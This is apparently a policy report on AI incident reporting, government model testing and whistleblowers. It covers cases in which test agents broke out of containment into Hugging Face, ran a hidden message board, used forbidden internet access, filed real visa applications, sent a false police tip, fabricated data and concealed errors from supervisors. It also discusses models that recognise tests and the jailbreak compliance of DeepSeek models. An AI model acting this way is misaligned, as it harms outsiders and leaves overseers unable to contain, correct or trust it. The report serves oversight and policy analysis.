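Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned that the intruders were its own agents. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that the company was unaware of the breach until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later. OpenAI says its own monitoring alerted it. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 July, eight days before OpenAI identified them, which does not fit a delay of several weeks.

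An OpenAI team detected part of the problem in late May, when it noticed the agents' message board and forbidden internet access, but it failed to classify them as a reason to stop the tests. Correction also failed, because in July the company repaired only the faults it knew about before letting the tests resume. The October guidance addresses these failures quite directly by advising developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels, discard infrastructure after one use where possible, and verify containment before agents resume work.

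On 14 May, two days after OpenAI's agents left their first message, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities met to discuss in general terms how to manage AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the findings, lists work still to be done on evidence collection, information sharing and dividing responsibility more clearly between developers, deployers and users.

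California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This is unsurprising given the wording of the law, since the breach injured nobody and the theft of some datasets and credentials fell far short of $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, but OpenAI could have answered that its agents got around a barrier without deceiving anyone, or that the event did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The second answer is debatable, because a model breaking into an outside company unasked is fairly good evidence that its developer can't reliably contain it.

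OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the incident, which California, its home state, could not require it to report. Under the European Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if no one is injured. If the five-day deadline ran from 19 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, it would have expired on 24 July. But GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation, or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Other developers had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

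A report in May would have been much more useful than one in July. Under the October definitions, an agent that obtained forbidden internet access had probably caused a control incident, and the message board was at least a near miss. If the team that saw both had recognised this and reported it, officials would have had more than six weeks' warning before the agents entered Hugging Face. Officials might also have asked what the agents were saying to each other.

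### Three delays

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions that its models had taken during testing. Hoefer describes two of them. One model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy did not load, the model went to the State Department's public website and used the real form. It submitted 20 unfinished applications this way, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them and said that the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported this incident to the government. In July another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October.

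The police complained that the tip took roughly two months to detect and report. Almost all of that time passed between the event and its detection, and notice followed perhaps a week or two later. A law requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery could have shortened the delay by no more than that week or two, while better monitoring could have shortened it by about two months.

Incidents are also hard to detect for the people they affect. A police department that receives a false tip has no obvious way to tell that an AI system wrote it, let alone which company's system. Under the October guidance, developers should set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, but those channels only help people who know which developer to contact.

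The delay from notice to correction is harder to measure, because a company can announce a fix long before anyone knows whether it works. In the visa case, the model was filing applications on the live site in May and could still do so in August. A strict list of permitted websites, which the guidance also recommends, would have blocked both rounds as long as the State Department was not on the list. At OpenAI, by contrast, a correction came within days of the outage that the agents caused in early July, but it dealt with the wrong problem. A deadline for correction would therefore need to include a test of whether the correction worked, which is probably why the guidance tells developers to verify containment first.

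Neither of Anthropic's incidents would have triggered a report under California's definition, because they hurt nobody. But the false tip could have sent officers to an innocent person's door. An official who wanted to know how often agents in tests act on the real world by mistake would learn more from ten events like these than from one disaster.

There seem to be plenty of incidents to report. Merken and Scarcella mention that some Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Wheatley reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, all from the previous six months and all involving systems still in development. Agents fabricated data, put files on the open internet without permission, and concealed errors from their human supervisors. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026),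 AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demands

President Trump unveiled the Super Intelligence Force in early October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. After Anthropic's disclosure, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

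The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Michael was assigned to build a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The system would cover more than the October guidance does, because it includes attacks by people as well as misbehaviour by models.

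The members did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting, so "must" had no basis in statute. Companies still have reason to take the demand seriously, because the same administration has asked developers to restrict who can use their models. This kind of informal power may lead companies to file reports, but it also makes the consequences of a candid report unpredictable. A company that can't tell whether a report will bring a phone call or a blocked release has a reason to describe the event as mildly as it can.

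By 12 November, Michael was describing progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Reuters described a discussion, and the task force has not adopted a rule. The task force does not include CISA, one of the agencies behind the October guidance. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports experts' view that without CISA, the group could have trouble working with companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy suppliers.

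At the same meeting, the task force discussed how these infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Later that month it recommended that federal agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a CSIS newsletter. Stan (2026) writes in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* that a presidential memo dated 7 December then gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting and to propose ways of easing the liability it can bring. Companies would remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report.

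The relief is mainly for companies that suffer attacks. Hugging Face easily fits that description because it was the victim of an intrusion. It is much less clear that OpenAI would, since its agents carried out the intrusion. Under the memo, agencies also only have to propose changes. A president can tell agencies to be lenient with a company but can't stop its customers or shareholders from suing. Congress could block such lawsuits, and a 2015 law already protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats, though it is due to lapse on 11 December 2026.

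### What aviation shows about confidential reporting

The usual model for non-punitive reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up after a crash. On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

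In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so from 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, received the reports instead. NASA's staff remove identifying details, warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and put the reports in a public database. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have since sent in more than two million reports.

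A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days, but only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and showed no lack of competence, and if the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

Compulsory reporting continues alongside confidential reporting. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent investigator, immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents. The board determines and publishes the probable cause, and US law bars the use of its report in civil lawsuits for damages. Injured passengers can still sue using factual evidence from other sources.

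For anyone designing a similar system for AI, the number of aviation reports is good evidence that people will admit mistakes when they trust the recipient and have something to gain. It is weaker evidence that reporting made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The reports also can't be used to calculate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them.

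Frontier AI differs from aviation in two ways that affect reporting. The aviation system depends on anonymity among many thousands of individuals, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and anyone in the industry could probably guess which company's agent had invented a homicide. Pilots also help protect their own lives when they report a hazard, whereas an AI company can have a commercial interest in keeping a near miss quiet, especially just before a release or a share offering.

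These differences make a purely voluntary system less promising for AI than for aviation. A sensible system would require companies to report control incidents above some level of severity, including those in internal testing, and would accept voluntary, confidential reports of near misses. A duty to report near misses would be hard to enforce anyway, because an official would have to prove that a company should have seen a danger in an event it may never have recorded.

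Who receives the reports also matters. CAISSI mostly tests models and writes guidance, and is the closest thing the US government has to NASA's role in aviation. But the SAFE AI Act would give it power to limit how fast companies' models improve, which would make it more like the FAA in 1975. If Michael oversaw the reporting system, reports would go to an official whose task force has already said what it won't tolerate. If Congress wants frank reports of near misses, it should probably have them sent to an office that can't fine developers or delay their models.

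### GovAI's recommendations and the case against safe harbours

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the US states and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable agent attribution, so that investigators can trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
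5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face case supports most of these. The breach began in internal testing. Better attribution could have shortened the three days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery of its own involvement. An independent investigator could have asked why the managers in July did not know what a team had seen in May, which is an uncomfortable question for a company to ask itself. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

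The recommendation on data costs little and may be the most urgent, since investigators can't examine logs that have been deleted. Keeping logs that include customers' conversations would put their privacy at risk, so a rule should say how long companies keep them and who may read them. None of the seven recommendations would directly require developers to monitor their agents more closely, although Anthropic lost two months to slow detection.

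Safe harbours are the most controversial of the seven. The case for them is that, without one, a company's lawyers may advise it to report late, briefly or not at all. A candid report may set out exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

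The objection is that safe harbours shield negligence. Suppose a developer saves money on containment, one of its agents damages a hospital's computer systems, and the company files a prompt and honest report. If the company then faces no consequences, the hospital pays for the damage, and a competitor that spent more on containment is at a disadvantage. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar view of AI companies that want the government to act as a liability shield, telling them "we cannot absolve you of responsibility".

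Aviation regulators deliberately shield some negligence because they decided that the information was worth more than the punishment. A pilot who carelessly drifts off an assigned altitude and reports it may escape a suspension. But the protection doesn't cover accidents or deliberate violations, and it never stops a victim from suing. A safe harbour for AI could have the same limits. It could reduce a regulator's fine for late or missing safeguards and keep the text of the report out of court, while leaving the hospital free to sue and prove the same facts with other evidence. It could exclude false reports and companies that had a similar incident before and failed to fix the cause.

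With those limits, the objection is much weaker against protection for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate. It remains stronger against protection for serious incidents, because a large developer can treat even a lawsuit as a business expense, and a regulator's penalty may be the only thing that changes its behaviour.

It is also unclear how much fear of liability holds reports back. Anthropic had no safe harbour when it told the government about the visa applications, and neither did OpenAI when it published its six incidents. The long delays at Philadelphia and Hugging Face came mostly from failing to notice or understand what agents were doing, so a promise of leniency would not have shortened them much. Safe harbours should help most with events that a company understands but hesitates to report. If its executives have decided to hide an event, officials will probably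 depend on an employee to report it.

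## Government testing of models and the staff it needs

If a developer reports that its new model completed 60 percent of the tasks in a hacking test, an official who knows nothing else can't tell whether that is alarming. The tasks might be student exercises or attacks on a realistic company network. The model might have had one attempt at each task or fifty, and the developer's staff might have spent an afternoon or a month finding the best way to prompt it. Unless someone in the government can ask about these details and judge the answers, officials have to accept the developer's opinion of how dangerous its model is.

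Britain set up the first government body for testing frontier models partly for this reason. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), argued that governments needed to develop their own technical expertise to act responsibly. Older industries provide some evidence for this. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared seven American systems for enforcing security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Fewer companies complied where the body in charge lacked authority, resources or expertise, or where the requirements, checks or penalties were weak.

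### How a government tests a model

A testing body has to do six things, and a mistake in any of them can make a dangerous model look safe:

1. Get access to the model. Testers learn something from the version that customers use. They learn more from a version without safeguards, because it shows what a thief could get out of the model, and more again if they can read the model's reasoning and the developer's own test results.
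2. Choose the tests. Testers start from a harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and work out which tasks someone would have to complete to cause it.
3. Elicit the model's capabilities, which means drawing out its best performance. Testers supply software tools, try different instructions and allow plenty of attempts, because a determined attacker would do the same.
4. Interpret the results. A high score may mean that the model saw the answers in training, and a low one that the testers' software broke.
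5. Advise the developer on safeguards and the government on the danger.
6. Test again after the developer has changed the model or its safeguards.

AISI published results in March 2026 that show how much elicitation matters. Its staff had built a simulated company network that a model could take over only by completing 32 steps in order, which they estimated would take a human expert about 14 hours. They tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and limited each run to 10 million tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes). The oldest model, GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. When the testers allowed 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent. The best single run completed 22 steps. An attacker could buy the extra tokens without needing any more skill, so a government that tested only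 with the smaller budget would have underestimated the danger.

CAISI, the American testing centre, has measured models' safeguards as well as their abilities. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because the company publishes its models' weights. A finding that foreign models are less safe than American ones suits the US government politically, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to want other governments to be able to repeat the test.

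Most of the work produces no public report. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer that Britain's AI minister gave in April, states that AISI had tested more than 30 models from leading companies and that it suggests mitigations to them. Its advice to ministers can reach Parliament quickly. AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November that AI capabilities might, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read part of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

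Testing can also cause accidents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September that AISI was among the organisations whose agents had taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the work, investigated and published its findings, and it is now restricting internet access and monitoring evaluations as they run. A body that asks companies to contain their agents needs to contain its own at least as well, especially if it tests model versions without safeguards.

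### Executive Order 14409

In the United States, government testing of models before release rests on an executive order, because Congress has passed no law on it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a set of tests and a framework for access to models, in consultation with other agencies.

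The tests are classified benchmarks of a model's hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. Officials must protect the company's secrets while they have access. The order bars reading this section as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

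The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so officials may have more than 30 days before the public gets it if the partners try it for a while first. But the order doesn't give officials access when the developer finishes training the model or first uses it internally, which may be months earlier.

The benchmarks also measure only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help an amateur make a pathogen or habitually deceived its operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from safety, including whether models act on human values, towards security against outside threats. It warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order provides no new money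 and leaves unclear which agency has the resources to develop the benchmarks. It also warns that government systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers.

The administration finished the framework roughly on time but did not publish it. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final and that companies would come to discuss it the next day, but gave no details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …* listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and who is allowed to read it.

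Conner calls the scheme a de facto licensing system, although the order forbids reading it as one. In July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, had already asked whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The order contains no penalty for a developer that refuses access. But the administration has restricted the release of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so companies may not feel free to refuse. This makes them more likely to participate, but also makes it unclear what they are agreeing to.

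The NSA's double role has drawn criticism too. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also notes that no public criteria exist for becoming a trusted partner, a status that gives a company early use of very powerful models, and would have NIST publish them. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts keep them from depending on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors in the benchmarks than to resist pressure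 from the officials who run them.

### The September accord and the auditors

On 29 September the White House announced a second voluntary arrangement, an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

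The accord set no dates, but the companies and the Super Intelligence Force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

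Stan points out that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, meet the deadline, and see no findings for a year. The accord is also nonbinding, according to a Semafor passage in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that missed every date would break no law. The value of the audits will depend on terms that the published dates don't settle, above all whether the auditor may examine models in internal use and whether it reports to the government or only to the company that pays it.

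One of the four principles Burnham put to MPs in November was independent verification by experts who might work inside the AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would put government evaluators inside them. An outside auditor sees what the company has prepared on the days of the visit, whereas an embedded evaluator could have noticed OpenAI's agents leaving each other messages and asked why nobody had stopped the tests. But people who share an office with a company's staff for a year come to like them and accept their assumptions, so an agency would need to rotate its evaluators and should probably have someone who has never worked at the company review their conclusions.

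Control over publication matters as much as access. At the same hearing Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but a reader would need the full text to judge them, which a government could do if it received a copy.

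### Three testing bodies compared

CAISSI, AISI and the EU AI Office do overlapping work with very different legal powers.

| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel access | None | None | Yes, since August 2026, with fines for refusal |
| Access in practice | Agreements with developers, covering models before and after release | Voluntary, including before release | Documents first, then the model itself |
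| Money and staff | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023; more than 100 technical staff by 2025 | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work on AI |
| What it publishes | Some evaluations, including of Chinese models | Trends, methods and some results for named models | Mostly guidance; companies' submissions are confidential |

The figures for money and staff are one to three years old and do not measure the same thing, so they give only a rough idea of scale. AISI looks much better funded than CAISI was at the start, although the American AI industry is many times larger than the British one. Narayan has also announced £115 million for two more British programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

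To get access to major new models, CAISSI depends on agreements such as those its predecessor made with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public reporting of the tests. Under Executive Order 14409, CAISSI's parent agency, NIST, is only one of the agencies that the lead agencies consult. CAISSI, the country's specialist testing centre, therefore has a smaller formal role in testing frontier models than the NSA, whose main work is espionage.

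AISI has no more legal power than CAISI but appears to have had broader access. A minister told MPs in May 2026 that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example, according to a record published by Westminster Brief. However, "engaged with" could mean anything from a phone call to weeks of testing, and ministers have an interest in describing the relationship favourably.

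Through its AI Office, the European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. It can do this if a company's documents don't settle whether the company complies with the AI Act, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk. But most of the office's staff are not model testers, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with evaluations. Access is of little use if the people who demand it don't know which version to ask for or how to test it, and companies will quickly notice that lack of expertise.

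### What a good result can miss

Voluntary access is likely to fail in the cases that matter most. A company that trusts its model and safeguards loses little by letting a government test them, but one with something to hide can refuse, send a slightly older version, or delay until after release. The tester in a voluntary scheme also has a reason to be undemanding. Mitch and colleagues argue that strict requirements deter companies from joining voluntary programmes. An agency that blocked or embarrassed one developer might also find the next one less willing to share.

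Time is short even when a company cooperates. Testers have to set up secure access, learn how to prompt an unfamiliar model, run their tests, check odd results, and explain their findings to people who can act on them. AISI's experience with token budgets suggests that rushed tests tend to underestimate a model's capabilities. Thirty days is probably enough time to run existing benchmarks but not to develop a new one when a model does something unexpected. Testers with access during training could prepare in advance.

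Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found. If a model acts more cautiously when it recognises a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Testers can make their tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed, or compare its behaviour with logs of real use inside the company. Comparison with logs is probably the hardest method for a model to defeat, and it requires access that voluntary agreements are least likely to provide. Some of AISI's hacking results are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model can't take over a simulated network without having the ability to do so. The problem mainly affects low scores and tests of a model's intentions.

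Even accurate results go out of date. According to Narayan, AISI found in May that the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year, so a reassuring result from last winter is almost no evidence about the models companies are using now. By December, two OpenAI tools had broken AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). Once models pass the hardest test, testers can't use it to tell a model that barely passed from one that is far more dangerous, and they have to build another.

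Developers can improve a model after release by giving it better tools or letting it work for longer, so a single test before release is not enough. A government would need to retest the main models every few months, which takes more staff than testing each one once.

### Hiring testers and keeping them

Governments compete for testers with the companies whose models they test. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. Leading developers can pay experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares. Public bodies can offer other attractions, such as early access to several companies' models and direct influence on policy, and AISI has recruited well with them. Geoffrey Irving, for example, came from Google DeepMind. If companies stopped sharing their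 models, AISI would also lose some of its appeal to staff.

Executive Order 14409 required the federal personnel office to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. That should help with the hacking benchmarks, but a network security expert won't necessarily know how to tell whether a model is concealing its abilities.

People who move between governments and developers bring useful knowledge. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where a company would look for problems and which of its claims to doubt. But a tester who hopes to work for a company later may hesitate to give its model a bad report. A tester who leaves for a company also knows much of what the government's tests contain, which could help the company train its models to pass them.

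In 2026 Matt Clifford, who had advised the British prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it involving AI. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made beforehand, what would stop Clifford from sharing commercially valuable information, and whether ministers thought any conflict was too serious to manage by having the person sit out particular decisions.

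A long ban on joining any frontier developer would prevent most such conflicts, but it would drive away many good candidates, because these companies are the main private employers in the field. A narrower rule seems better. Testers could declare any job talks, stop work on a company's models once talks with it begin, and wait a year after leaving before dealing with their old agency on that company's behalf. Senior officials and the heads of public funding bodies have more influence and more alternatives, so stricter limits on them would hurt recruitment less.

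### "Guardrails for growth" and the British government's reply

Britain has gone furthest in debating whether governments should be able to demand access to models. On 18 November 2026 Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for growth*, a report that names ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. The committee says Britain lacks, among other things, statutory powers for model access, independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. It praises AISI but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. It also says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

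An MP had raised that kind of disagreement in January, asking what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought posed a serious risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Narayan replied that AI should be regulated at the point of use and pointed to powers in sector-specific laws. Those powers may help against someone who misuses a model in a hospital or a bank, but they are poorly suited to stopping a company in California from publishing a model's weights.

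In 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the science committee, proposed the milder remedy of publicly naming any developer that did not submit its models for testing, as Professional Security's *MPs on AI* records. He called on the next government to do this because developers had promised at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to submit them. Labour ministers later agreed that AI needed its own legislation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. They said they would put AISI on a statutory footing, but they aimed to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, so the plan might not have compelled developers to hand over models.

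The present government's statements have not been consistent. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In the first week of December the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release. He also said that making the risks go away was not as easy as passing a law (Corbett, 2026). Constantin reports that Reynolds feared Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed one. Officials fear, more specifically, that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a regulator.

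American companies are unlikely to abandon British customers over a testing requirement. They still sell in the European Union, where the Commission can already demand access and impose much larger fines, although they would give up less by leaving Britain because it is a smaller market. Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is true, but a law on sales might only get AISI a model shortly before its British launch, when the company had been using it for months.

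The fear about early access is harder to dismiss, because companies give it voluntarily and could stop at any time. That dependence is also an argument for a law, since AISI has a reason to avoid displeasing companies or the US government even without a regulator in the country. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggests reducing the conflict by making AISI an independent technical body without regulatory powers, so that companies could continue to trust it. A separate regulator could then have the power to require access, but use it only when a developer refused a reasonable request. Companies that already cooperate would notice little change, though they might still share less in conversation if they thought AISI's staff would pass it on.

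### Countries without a frontier developer

Britain has a respected testing institute but still worries about losing access to models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Smaller countries have even less to bargain with. Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor an institute as good as Britain's, but their hospitals and banks will use the same models and their networks are exposed to the same attacks.

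It is unknown whether American arrangements prevent sharing with allies. Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention foreign governments, and Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with them. Even if it doesn't, two parts of the order could limit sharing. The benchmarks are classified, so the NSA could pass results only to governments cleared to receive them, which would favour its close intelligence partners. The order also makes the government's access subject to nondisclosure requirements. Depending on how the agencies have written these, officials might need the developer's consent to tell an ally what they found.

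For now, other governments have several partial substitutes. Any country with skilled testers can examine open-weight models, including many of the best Chinese ones, without permission. But testing can start only after release, when nobody can recall the copies. EU members share the AI Office's powers, so Estonia, unlike Britain, has a legal route to information. Countries can also read what AISI publishes or work with other institutes. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore, founded an international network of testing institutes in 2024, which has since run joint tests. Working together helps members agree on methods and test models in more languages, but it doesn't give them access to models that developers choose not to share.

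An agreement to share warnings would be easier to reach than one to share models. If American testers found that a new model could break into a common type of hospital software, an ally would need to know about the weakness and how soon attackers might be able to exploit it. It wouldn't need the model or the classified test that revealed the problem. Britain will have a chance to propose such an agreement when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Byrne's committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety. Most of the useful provisions in such a convention would need American agreement, since American companies and agencies hold most of the information.

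## Whistleblowers as a source for governments

A developer decides what goes into its filings and, under voluntary schemes, what government testers see. Its employees often know what it left out. A whistleblower is someone who learns of danger or wrongdoing through their work and reports it to a person who might be able to act on it.

### What employees can reveal

Companies sometimes conceal how they are using a model. In 2022 Microsoft tried out GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, in a version of the Bing search engine in India without approval from OpenAI's safety board. According to a letter from two Democratic lawmakers, Warren and Trahan, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee reported it. Even thorough testing of GPT-4 could not have revealed that people in India were already using it.

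Employees also know which warnings their managers ignored. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October, which relied on New York Times reporting. OpenAI's published timeline describes staff who saw strange behaviour and did not understand it, which better staff training might fix. If the letter's account is right, executives knew about the weakness in monitoring and accepted it to meet a deadline, which training wouldn't fix.

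The same case shows how insiders can expose a misleading answer to the government. Representative Greg Casar, who led the October letter, had asked OpenAI about its security lapses in August. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the company's reply insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released its logs. Casar could see that the logs were missing, but the lawmakers say the reply also left out the two employees' warnings, which no one could have noticed without already knowing about them. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state may need insiders to identify false ones.

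Secret projects are harder to uncover because the company picks who works on them. A large training run still needs engineers, security staff and people to pay the electricity bill, and any of them could disclose it. But as companies hand more of their research to AI agents, fewer people need to know about a project, so governments won't be able to rely on employees as much as they can now.

### What a disclosure needs in order to work

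The law has to protect whistleblowers, including contractors and former employees, and it has to cover the subject of their warning. The recipient has to understand the warning and have the power to investigate it. Officials have to keep the whistleblower's name secret, and if the company finds out anyway and retaliates, the whistleblower needs a remedy.

In American law, whistleblowers' protection often depends on whom they tell. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Paul Somers had complained only to senior management, so the act did not protect him. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should protect a warning regardless of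 the channel. It makes little sense to give less protection to an employee who tells a manager first, as most companies ask staff to do, though there are reasons to keep some information out of the newspapers.

It is difficult to keep a whistleblower's identity secret at a frontier developer because perhaps only six people saw a particular test result. If an official writes to the company about that result, the company can narrow the source to those six. The official could instead ask every developer the same question, or request a whole category of records that includes the result.

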